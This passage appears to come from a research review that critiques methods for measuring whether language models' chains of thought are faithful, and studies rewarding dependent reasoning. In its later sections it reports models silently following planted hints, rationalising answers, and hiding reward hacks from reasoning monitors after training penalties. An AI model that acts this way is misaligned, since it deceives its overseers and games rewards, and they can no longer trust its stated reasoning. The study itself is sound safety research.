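To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a quicker test that measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They took this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully.

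Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, objected that a weak model may give the same answer twice because it is biased toward the letter A. They shuffled the answer options, counted how often a model without a chain still chose the same letter, and divided the same-answer rate by that figure. Much of the apparent unfaithfulness of small models disappeared. The corrected measure also correlated strongly with accuracy, with a straight line accounting for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% (R² = 0.025) before the correction. They doubted that a measure so closely correlated with accuracy could be a good measure of faithfulness.

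Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A and a model that always answers correctly both have a same-answer rate of 100%. The first scores 1 because it picks the same letter after every shuffle. The second scores 4 because the right option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time.

The objection holds even without the correlation, because a capable model may give the same answer with or without a chain of thought and still use the chain when it has one.

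### Mistakes spread further on harder problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of the mistake test. They took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. A second model then sorted the continuations. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, from 21,238 continuations:

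| Benchmark | Accuracy with no edit | Ignored the mistake | Openly corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The distinction between ignoring and correcting a mistake is unreliable. When Jia and Mu gave the judging model four prompts, the share of continuations it classed as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%. The last column didn't depend on the prompt. Its results fit what Lanham and colleagues found on easy and hard benchmarks. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, likewise found fewer consequential steps on easier problems when they resampled from each step.

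The kind of edit also differed by benchmark, with changed numbers on GSM8K and misleading sentences on the other two. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Misleading sentences led to wrong answers in 6.5% of GSM8K continuations, and changed numbers did so in 64.5% of continuations on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit.

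That last figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. On the same multistep arithmetic, misleading sentences caused wrong answers only about 19–24% of the time, so changing numbers roughly tripled the rate. They entered the factors into the analysis one after another, which attributes any shared variation to whichever factor is entered first. Difficulty clearly matters, but testing arithmetic with misleading sentences will probably underestimate how much the model relies on its chain of reasoning.

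Jia and Mu argue that making the model continue the chain, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, stops it from solving the problem from scratch. But the question is still in the model's context, and one of their example corrections begins "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". The model can therefore recompute an altered line from the question, so the low rate on GSM8K doesn't show that it ignores correct lines.

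Some wrong answers on hard problems may also have had other causes. Human annotators checked one sample of BIG-Bench Hard responses that a keyword rule had marked as spreading the mistake, and reclassified 40% of them as ignoring it.

### Predicting the wrong answer in advance

A more specific test is whether the answer changes to the value that the edit implies. If the model follows 12 × 3 = 35 through the rest of the pen chain, it should answer 67.50. An answer of 12 would show that the edit disrupted the model, but not that the model used the 35.

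Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built problems where every edit has a predicted answer. Each prompt lists facts about made-up names and asks the model to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down the name it reaches at each step. For every step, they also ran a version of the prompt with one fact changed to lead to a different name.

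They then changed the model's internal state and left the visible text alone. A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers (activations) for every token. At the tokens where the model had written a name, they replaced the activations at one layer with those from the altered run. The page still showed the original name, while the model's later computation received information about the other one. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed as follows:

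| Intervention | Answer changed to the predicted name |
|---|---|
| Activations replaced at the step | 76.9% |
| Same activations placed at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activations replaced at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Name edited in the text of the step | 88.2% |

This is good evidence that the model used what it had written, at least on problems it couldn't answer from memory. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its steps less. Its rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six.

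Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its steps, by about 11 points here and by 20 points on the shortest problems. The gap may also arise because replacing activations at one layer is a weaker intervention. The original name is still in the text, and the layers below the replacement have already processed it. Even replacing the original fact worked only 83% of the time, less often than text edits did. (The paper puts the step's effect at about 96% of that ceiling, but 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%.) The paper's lasting contribution is the predicted answer, which researchers could also use with ordinary text edits.

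Other researchers study the model's internal features without changing any particular step. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after its chain. Removing these features makes the direct answer less likely, but the amount of overlap hardly predicts how much less. A chain that activates the same features as the answer therefore may not have contributed to it.

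### Planting a whole argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a complete flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let it carry on. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, each leading to a particular wrong answer, for 7,186 problems in seven areas. To count as faithful, a model has to meet two conditions:

- Its reasoning, explanation and final answer must all support the same conclusion, both with and without the planted argument, unless the model says what was wrong with the earlier part.
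- The planted argument must change the conclusion of either the new reasoning or the final answer.

The test excludes problems where the planted argument agrees with the model's original position. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the remaining cases were unfaithful. Most of these failed the first condition after the insertion, often because the model dropped the planted argument without comment and gave another answer. On average, 24% of cases were faithful for programming, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions.

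Together, the two conditions can make a model count as unfaithful when it openly corrects an error. Suppose the model reads the planted argument, points out the faulty multiplication and returns to its original answer. A reader would want this, and Jia and Mu would class it as an open correction. But it is unfaithful by Han and colleagues' formula, because neither the model's conclusion nor its answer has changed. This may account for some of the low scores in programming and mathematics, where errors are easier to pin down.

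RFEval is more informative about cases where a model changes course without saying so, which are a problem for anyone monitoring its reasoning. In two families of models, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the share of faithful cases, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that the usual rewards target correct answers and tidy formatting, so nothing discourages a model from contradicting its own reasoning.

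### Giving every step a score

The True Thinking Score, from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measures how much each step affects the probability of the final answer. They change the numbers in a step by 1 to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and force an answer straight afterwards. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

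TTS(s) = ½ × ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| ),

where y is the model's final answer, s is the step, C is everything before it in the chain, and a prime marks an altered version.

The second comparison accounts for redundancy. Suppose that after the intact pen chain the model gives 68.40 a probability of 0.99, and changing the numbers in Step 5 lowers this only to 0.95, because Steps 3 and 4 already imply the result. With the earlier steps altered, the same change might lower the probability from 0.80 to 0.10. The differences are 0.04 and 0.70, and the score is their average, 0.37. A test that used only the intact context would have made Step 5 look almost useless.

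On the MATH benchmark, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative". When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved competition problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

The test forces an answer before the model writes any later steps, so the score can miss effects that depend on those steps, as with the base-16 question. Step 1 of the pen chain could score about zero even if the model would have used the 36 two lines later. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps score higher on average. So a low score is weak evidence that the model doesn't use an early step, and stronger evidence for a step near the end, such as a check that follows the answer.

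They also deleted steps from finished chains and asked for the answer again. Removing the lowest-scoring half hardly affected accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The score therefore identifies the steps a model needs to extract an answer, though this doesn't show that the model could have written the chain without the others. Training a model on the shortened chains did make its reasoning shorter without reducing accuracy. The paper reports a 66% reduction on MATH, but its table shows a drop of a third, from 732 tokens to 488.

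Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask where in a chain the influence lies. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and measure the model's lead, which is the gap between its raw score for the correct answer and its raw score for the strongest wrong one. They report the percentage of the lead that disappears:

NLDD = 100 × (lead with the full chain − lead with the corrupted chain) / |lead with the full chain|.

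On school mathematics problems, corrupting the reasoning steps removed about 96% of the lead in versions of Llama and DeepSeek and 61% in Gemma. On logic puzzles, Gemma answered 99% correctly, but corrupting the steps increased its lead by about half, so it evidently wasn't relying on them there.

Ye and colleagues report that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and then decays. Their table only partly supports this. Of the nine combinations of model and task, three peak within that range and a fourth peaks just below it. Two peak at the last step, so no decay can follow.

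Deleting the steps after the error also makes the result hard to interpret, as they acknowledge. The corrupted chain stops at the error while the full chain runs to the end, so a drop in the model's confidence may come from the missing steps rather than the error. Stopping an uncorrupted chain at the same point would separate the two effects.

### A survey of 16 models

All the scores that rely on probabilities or internal states exclude some of the most widely used models. Basu and Chakraborty needed only the text of the replies, so they could test commercial models as well as open ones. They used up to 500 examples per task and carried out three tests on each finished chain:

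- Necessity: remove one sentence at a time. The score is the share of removals that change the answer.
- Sufficiency: show one sentence at a time. The score is the share of sentences that recover the answer.
- Order: shuffle the sentences. The score is the share of shuffles that change the answer.

They combine the first two into a measure called step-level reasoning capacity:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

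If removing two of six sentences changes the answer and one of the six recovers it alone, SLRC is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28. A high value is meant to show that the model needs its steps together. These are the results for some of the models on film reviews, which they had to classify as positive or negative, and on school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC | Changed by shuffling |
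|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reviews | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.013 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mathematics | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 | 2.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5, reviews | 16.5% | 79.5% | 0.034 | 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5, mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, reviews | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.146 | 38% |
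| MiniMax-M2.5, mathematics | 28.4% | 70.5% | 0.084 | 27% |
| o4-mini, reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 91% |
| o4-mini, mathematics | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 | 84% |

Basu and Chakraborty also had the models answer without a chain, and used the difference in accuracy, together with necessity, to define three modes. In "genuine reasoning", the chain raises accuracy by more than 20 points and necessity is above 20%. In "scaffolding", the chain helps as much but necessity is lower, as for Kimi in mathematics. In "decoration", the chain adds little accuracy and necessity is low. They conclude that most leading models produce decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes it genuine, with o4-mini as the clearest case.

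### Answers that the software couldn't read

The o4-mini results can't be taken at face value. Given a single sentence of its chain, o4-mini matched its earlier answers on film reviews 1.6% of the time. There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would match about half the time. The prompt also included the review itself, so the model could have ignored the sentence and just classified the review. To score 1.6% with readable answers, it would have had to choose the opposite answer in more than 98% of cases.

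Much more likely, the software usually found no answer in the reply. The methods section describes taking the last sentiment word as the answer but gives no rule for replies without one. Counting a missing answer as a different answer would raise necessity and the effect of shuffling and lower sufficiency, which is the pattern in o4-mini's rows. If readable replies matched the original answer at least half the time, then at most 3.2% of the single-sentence replies were readable, and at most 18% of those after a shuffle.

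The survey doesn't identify a cause. The output limit is one possible cause, because o4-mini's hidden reasoning counts towards it and a low limit can leave the visible reply empty. Empty replies would also explain why o4-mini's figures for mathematics and film reviews are almost the same, although the tasks have little in common.

Other results in the survey show similar signs of a problem. When asked to classify reviews without a chain, Kimi was right 3% of the time, and 0% with two more prompts that specified the format. MiniMax scored 0–1%. A model that guessed would get about half of them right, yet Basu and Chakraborty read these scores as proof that the models can't function without a chain. The scores are also the baseline for the accuracy gains, so they affect the three modes as well. In an earlier version of the analysis, a fault in reading the answers gave Claude a necessity of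 73% on news topics, which dropped to 3.5% after they fixed it.

The claim about reinforcement learning therefore has little support. Apart from o4-mini, the only evidence for it comes from two DeepSeek-R1 models. Single sentences from these models recovered the answer for film reviews 40% and 44% of the time, again less often than guessing would. RFEval's results suggest the opposite, although it measures something different. Checking the raw replies would show how many answers were missing.

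The low figures are safer to rely on, because missing replies would normally count as changes and raise the figures. On mathematics, shuffling changed at most 16% of answers in seven of the ten models with results, which fits the tolerance for reordering that other studies found. The higher figures for reviews are harder to interpret because the protocol never shows the model its own chain intact, so some of the 22% for Claude could come from asking again in a different format.

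### Two routes are enough to hide a necessary step

Low necessity can simply reflect redundancy, as in the repetitive chain about the "very, very slow" review. The same can happen in mathematics. Suppose that after the usual five lines a model checks the price of the pens another way:

- 90% of $3 is 2.70.
- 12 × 2.70 = 32.40.
- 90% of $5 is 4.50.
- 8 × 4.50 = 36.
- 32.40 + 36 = 68.40.

The chain now contains two complete routes to 68.40 that share no lines. Removing any one line leaves the other route intact, so necessity is 0% for all ten lines, even if the model uses both routes and would fail if both were removed.

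Basu and Chakraborty reject this possibility. They argue that if a chain contains k independent routes, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, necessity is 0.1%, and they conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

The conclusion that GPT-5.4 has at least 1,000 routes doesn't follow from the formula. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, which for GPT-5.4 means at most 1,000 routes. Two routes would satisfy the formula. The premise is also too generous, because it allows disrupting one of two sufficient routes to change the answer up to half the time, when doing so would never change it.

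One of their own experiments suggests that redundancy affects necessity. They wrote short reviews with either a single cue or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models with low necessity on ordinary reviews, necessity was 3–18% with a single cue and 28–35% with conflicting cues. Chains about a single cue are probably more repetitive, while with conflicting cues one sentence can decide the answer.

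None of this shows that GPT-5.4 used its chain. Its necessity prompts included the review, so it may have classified the review directly. Removing steps in groups would help to separate the explanations, as when Dalton hid two neighbouring steps that both contained the carry. If the answer stays the same when any one step is removed but changes when a whole group is removed, the steps in that group could make up for one another's loss. If the answer stays the same without any chain, the model didn't need the chain, and only a test that plants a specific error can show whether the chain affects the answer when it is present.

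### How these tests compare with reordering

Reordering doesn't remove facts or introduce false ones. But unlike deletion, it can't distinguish a chain the model ignores from one the model treats as unordered evidence.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Main confound | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Later steps disappear | Question and earlier steps | The model may finish the reasoning unaided | Text |
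| Removing one step | One step disappears | Question and other steps | Other steps may repeat its content | Text |
| Filler tokens | Dots replace the chain | Question and, if matched, length | Rows of dots are unfamiliar | Text |
| Paraphrasing | Wording | Meaning, if the paraphrase is good | Rewording may add or lose content | Text |
| Mistake, then continuation | One step and all that follow | Question and earlier steps | The model may recompute the step from the question | Continuing a partial chain |
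| Planted argument | Start of the reasoning | Question | An open correction can count as unfaithful | Editing the reasoning trace |
| True Thinking Score | Numbers in a step, with earlier steps intact or altered | Question and most of the wording | The answer comes before later steps can use the step | Answer probabilities |
| Decay along the chain | One step, with later ones deleted | Question and earlier steps | Losing the later steps also lowers confidence | Raw token scores |
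| Replaced activations | Internal state at one step | Text up to and including that step | The original word still affects lower layers | Model weights |
| Reordering | Position of the steps | Question and wording of each step | The answer moves, and words like "that" may change their meaning | Text, or answer probabilities for a graded score |

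## Using order sensitivity as a training reward

Researchers have also used tests of dependence as training rewards, to push models to write reasoning chains that their answers depend on. CRoS uses the order-sensitivity score as a reward, which measures how much less likely an answer becomes when the steps before it are shuffled.

### Why correct answers aren't enough

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that this reward shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, by whether it helps the model reach a correct answer. The reward therefore doesn't train a model to use its chain of thought when it can get the answer without it.

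Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for signs of this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checking. They measured the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) by cutting the chain after each token:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near 0 means that the answer was about as likely at the start of the chain as at the end.

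CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the chain ended up with little influence, training the model to answer without a chain improved accuracy about as much as training it with one.

A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another model, given the chain with its answer removed, reaches the same conclusion with and without the question. SR fell on 17 tasks. Adding CIR and SR to the reward improved both measures without lowering accuracy.

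### How CRoS works

CRoS uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several responses to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Yu, Chen and colleagues train the model as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a question.
2. A program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format.
3. A frozen copy of the model, saved before training, computes the order-sensitivity score of the chains that led to correct answers.
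4. The program ranks these chains by score and adds a bonus or penalty of up to 0.3.
5. GRPO adjusts the model according to how each response's total compares with the others.

The combined reward is

R = correct + 0.2 × format + λρ, with ρ = 2(rank − 1)/(c − 1) − 1,

where c is the number of correct responses, rank 1 is the lowest score and λ is 0.3. If only one response is correct, ρ is 0. Wrong answers get no bonus or penalty.

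Suppose five of the eight responses are correct and all eight have the right format. The correct ones get 0.90, 1.05, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.50, and the wrong ones get 0.20. If λ were 1, the lowest-ranked correct response would get 0.20, the same as a wrong one. This may be why the larger weight led to a lower average accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles, 39.8% compared with 41.3%.

Ranking is necessary because the scale of the raw scores varies from question to question. With raw scores and λ = 1, accuracy was 34.5%, worse than the 38.0% from rewarding correct answers alone. However, ranking ignores how much the scores differ. The top chain gets the full bonus even if its lead is tiny, and with only two shuffles per chain, that lead may be due to chance.

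Yu, Chen and colleagues compute the score with a frozen copy of the model so that no outside model contributes information. The frozen copy also prevents the model being trained from earning a higher score by getting worse at reading shuffled text. However, the score measures how much order matters to the frozen copy, so as training changes the model, the score becomes weaker evidence of how the model uses its own chain.

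### Accuracy and hints

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on two kinds of puzzle: questions about networks of siblings, friends and colleagues, and grids with missing numbers. They then tested it on new puzzles of both kinds and on five kinds it hadn't trained on, including Countdown, where the player combines numbers to reach a target.

They also inserted hints towards wrong answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Among the cases where a hint turned a right answer into the hinted one, they counted how often the chain acknowledged it. These are the results at the default difficulty:

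| Reward | Trained puzzles | Unseen puzzles | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2.0% | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| Correct answers only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| With early answering | 33.0% | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| With CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| With added mistakes | 34.5% | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| With SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| With CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

CRoS beat the best rival by 3 percentage points on unseen puzzles, a difference of only 15 problems out of 500. In a larger test with 2,500 problems, its accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 43.6% for rewarding correct answers alone and 40.6% for SR. CRoS also used a weight of 0.3, while its rivals used 1. With a weight of 1, CRoS scored 43.4% in the smaller test, slightly below SR. The researchers tried the lower weight with CIR and added mistakes, and both still scored below CRoS, but they didn't try it with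 SR.

CRoS scored highest at the default difficulty with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and with two other sets of training puzzles, though by only 0.2 points in one case. The gain in accuracy is probably real but small.

The hint result is clearer. Yu, Chen and colleagues compare it with the untrained model's 20.2%, and no rival reward improved on that score. Under a stricter rule that required the chain to name the source of the hint, CRoS scored 26.0% and the next best model scored 13.3%.

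In the paper's test of reasoning quality, CRoS produced more correct answers than training on correct answers alone (45.8% against 44.2%), but it did not make the reasoning behind a typical correct answer any sounder. With both methods, a judging model approved the chains behind about 42% of the correct answers, much the same share as for the untrained model. The paper reports better reasoning because the judge approved both the chain and the answer in more of CRoS's responses (19.4% against 18.8%), but that increase came from the larger number of correct answers.

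### How rival rewards went wrong

Early answering and CIR both cut the chain short and reward the model when this affects the answer. The average chain was 1,890 tokens after training on correct answers alone, but 350 with early answering and 316 with CIR. Only 27% of the early-answering chains and 30% of the CIR chains explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that when a chain has little useful content, the answer is close to a guess, which is likely to change when the chain is cut.

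On the puzzles used for training, CIR lowered accuracy by only 2 points, which is roughly consistent with the earlier finding that CIR and SR rewards preserve accuracy. The large loss was on unseen puzzles, and it depended on the training set. When the researchers trained only on the number grids, CIR reached 43.4% on unseen puzzles, second to CRoS.

Rewarding a model when added mistakes change its answer discourages it from correcting them. If the model reads 12 × 3 = 35 and writes "wait, that's 36", its answer stays the same and it loses the reward. With this reward, the share of chains containing words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. On Countdown, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%, while with CRoS it was 74%.

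Yu, Chen and colleagues blame the altered content, but the two methods also differ in which model reads the chain. With added mistakes, the model being trained continues the damaged chain itself, so it can learn to be less robust. CRoS uses a frozen reader instead. Testing added mistakes with a frozen reader would show how much of CRoS's advantage comes from preserving the content.

Other rewards have also had trouble combining faithfulness with accuracy. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward chains from which other models can reach consistent answers (*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*). When they added this to a reward for correctness, correctness stopped improving. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded vision-language models only for correct answers with a consistent chain. The models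 learned to follow correct captions or reasoning supplied in the input, but not to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

### More honest about hints, but more easily led

Yu, Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and faithfulness need not conflict. But the CRoS model also became more sycophantic, with a score of 0.218 compared with 0.106 before training. If this score is the share of questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, it is possible to estimate how often each model followed a hint silently:

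| Reward | Followed the hint, per 100 questions | Acknowledged it | Followed it silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 10.6 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Correct answers only | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 |
| With SR | 10.6 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| With CRoS | 21.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |

These estimates are rough because they multiply averages over four types of hint. Still, they suggest that someone monitoring the CRoS model would see more admissions but also miss more cases of undisclosed influence.

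In one example, the question is the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and the hint is a false answer in the question's metadata. The CRoS model correctly calculates 0.234375, notes that the metadata gives 0.24609375, tries to "recalculate to match the expected answer", and then gives the false answer. The model trained with added mistakes writes the false number as the product of its multiplication. Both final answers are wrong, but the CRoS chain is much more useful to a reader.

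The CRoS model also became less likely to refuse questions it should refuse. Its refusal rate fell from 70.2% to 64.9% on AbstentionBench, from 11.3% to 4.0% on the Impossible Test, and from 51.3% to 47.1% on SelfAware. Training on correct answers alone also lowered all three rates, but by less. Yu, Chen and colleagues think a model that relies more on its chain may carry an answer from the chain into its reply when it should have refused. They suspect this is an inherent drawback of rewarding dependence.

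### What earns a high score

The simplest way for a model to raise its score without reasoning better is to change its wording. For example, it could replace "10% of 76 is 7.60" with "10% of this value is 7.60", which can become false or ambiguous when the steps are shuffled. The score would probably rise, even though the calculation is the same and the line is less clear.

The position of the answer could also matter, as it did for the small models in Liu's experiments. CRoS uses a small model as its reader, doesn't hide the answer and doesn't keep the last step in place. A chain that states its answer once, at the end, may therefore score higher than one that also states it earlier.

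Useful steps can score low, too. The film observations should score close to zero, because they work in any order. A second, independent calculation of the pen price is a sensible check, but it would tend to lower the pen chain's score because it gives the reader another way to reach 68.40 after a shuffle.

The paper tests none of this directly. It doesn't count cross-references before and after training, and it doesn't test steps that are independent but necessary. The closest evidence is from Countdown, where a player can try many combinations in any order. The share of steps with calculations was 74% after training with CRoS and 80% after training based on correct answers alone, so any pressure against independent attempts was mild there. Better accuracy on unseen puzzles also suggests that the model learned more than new wording.

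One could check this directly by replacing every "this value" in the trained model's chains with the number it refers to, then measuring order sensitivity again. If the increase disappeared, it would have come from the wording.

### Google's accidental penalty

Rewards and penalties on written reasoning can also change what the reasoning mentions without improving the model's behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Open discussion of reward hacks fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

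Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), explains that this was a small run and not part of any production model. The 61% figure is for the frequency of words associated with hacking. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have increased from 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the reward could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

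Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains to the reward during training. It argues that this kind of training probably affects whether a model tends to write its reasoning down more than whether it needs to. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it, so it can easily learn not to mention it.

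The lesson applies to any score computed from text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that reward models evaluate what a model writes without access to its internal computation. Stronger models may also be better at producing text that scores well. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

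Unlike Google's penalty, CRoS doesn't react to particular admissions, and the trained model acknowledged hints more often. However, its training puzzles contained no hints. If they had, a line such as "the metadata gives the answer as 36" would have kept 36 likely wherever shuffling placed the line, which would have lowered the score. A chain with an invented derivation and no mention of the source could have ranked higher. CRoS might then discourage admissions, at least when a shortcut leads to an answer that the program accepts as correct. Yu, Chen and colleagues leave tests of reward hacking to future work.

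## Why dependence between steps does not by itself prove genuine reasoning

CRoS rewarded a model for chains whose order mattered, yet the reasoning behind a typical correct answer was no sounder afterwards. This is less puzzling than it looks, because people mean different things by "genuine reasoning":

- Validity: each step follows from the premises it uses.
- Use: the model reached its answer by way of the stated reasons.
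- Completeness: the chain leaves out no important cause of the answer.

These are close to the criteria that Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), where a justification has to be procedurally sound, causally relevant and complete. They call a chain faithful only if it meets all three. (The usual definition is looser, and allows a chain with an arithmetic slip to be faithful.)

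Changing a step and checking whether the answer changes only gives evidence about whether the model uses that step. A chain that carries an error through to its answer passes this test even though its reasoning is invalid. The test also can't show whether something outside the chain contributed to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* points out that a chain can be necessary for an answer and still omit information from the prompt that mattered.

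People, too, can write out valid reasoning that they didn't use to reach their answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, gives the example of someone who remembers the answer to 4 + 7 and writes out the working only on request.

### Linked steps can form an invalid argument

Suppose that out of 200 students, 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. How many like at least one? A model writes:

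- 200 × 0.4 = 80.
- 200 × 0.3 = 60.
- 80 + 60 = 140.

The last line uses the other two, so changing 80 to 90 would probably change the answer to 150. The chain could pass every test of dependence even though it counts 40 students twice and the right answer is 100.

The example comes from the instructions that Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, gave to GPT-4o for marking errors in reasoning traces. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on school mathematics with rewards for correct answers. GPT-4o translated each trace into formal logic and looked for four kinds of error:

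| Error | What it covers |
|---|---|
| False premise | Misreading the problem or assuming something it doesn't state |
| False rule | A wrong formula, an invalid inference or a missing necessary step |
| Calculator error | A slip in arithmetic |
| Format error | A final answer outside the required box |

A trace with no errors counted as locally coherent. The trained model produced a coherent trace on about 85% of the problems that only it solved, compared with 0% for the untrained model. On problems that both models solved, the trained model's rate was as high as 96%. Samineni and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves local coherence but does not guarantee a valid solution.

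The distinction is sound, but the experiment hardly tests it. Only traces with correct answers could count as coherent, so the untrained model's 0% is true by definition. The same rule meant that no trace with a wrong answer could count as coherent. GPT-4o was also a poor judge, with 57.8% accuracy on a set of hand-labelled responses. Half of those responses contained no errors, so marking every response as error-free would have scored about 50%.

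Arcuschin and colleagues have better evidence, from problems in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. One problem is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then ruled out every n from 2 upwards, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in the chain. Its answer, n = 1, is correct. A reader would still mark the conclusion as depending on the failed attempt, because the text presents that attempt as grounds for the conclusion.

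They looked for such shortcuts only in correct solutions, and manually checked the steps another model had flagged. When they ran the affected problems again, a shortcut appeared 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% across all problems. The stronger models classed the same steps as illogical when asked in a separate conversation. In each of three model families, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary one. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, but the likely cause, rewarding correct answers without checking the steps, is still common.

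### Rationalisation on ordinary questions

A chain of plausible steps may not contain the real reason for an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 chains, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

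They built 4,834 pairs of reversed questions like this about places, books, films and people, and sampled ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points across similar questions.
- The question it did worse on was the one where this bias led to the wrong answer.

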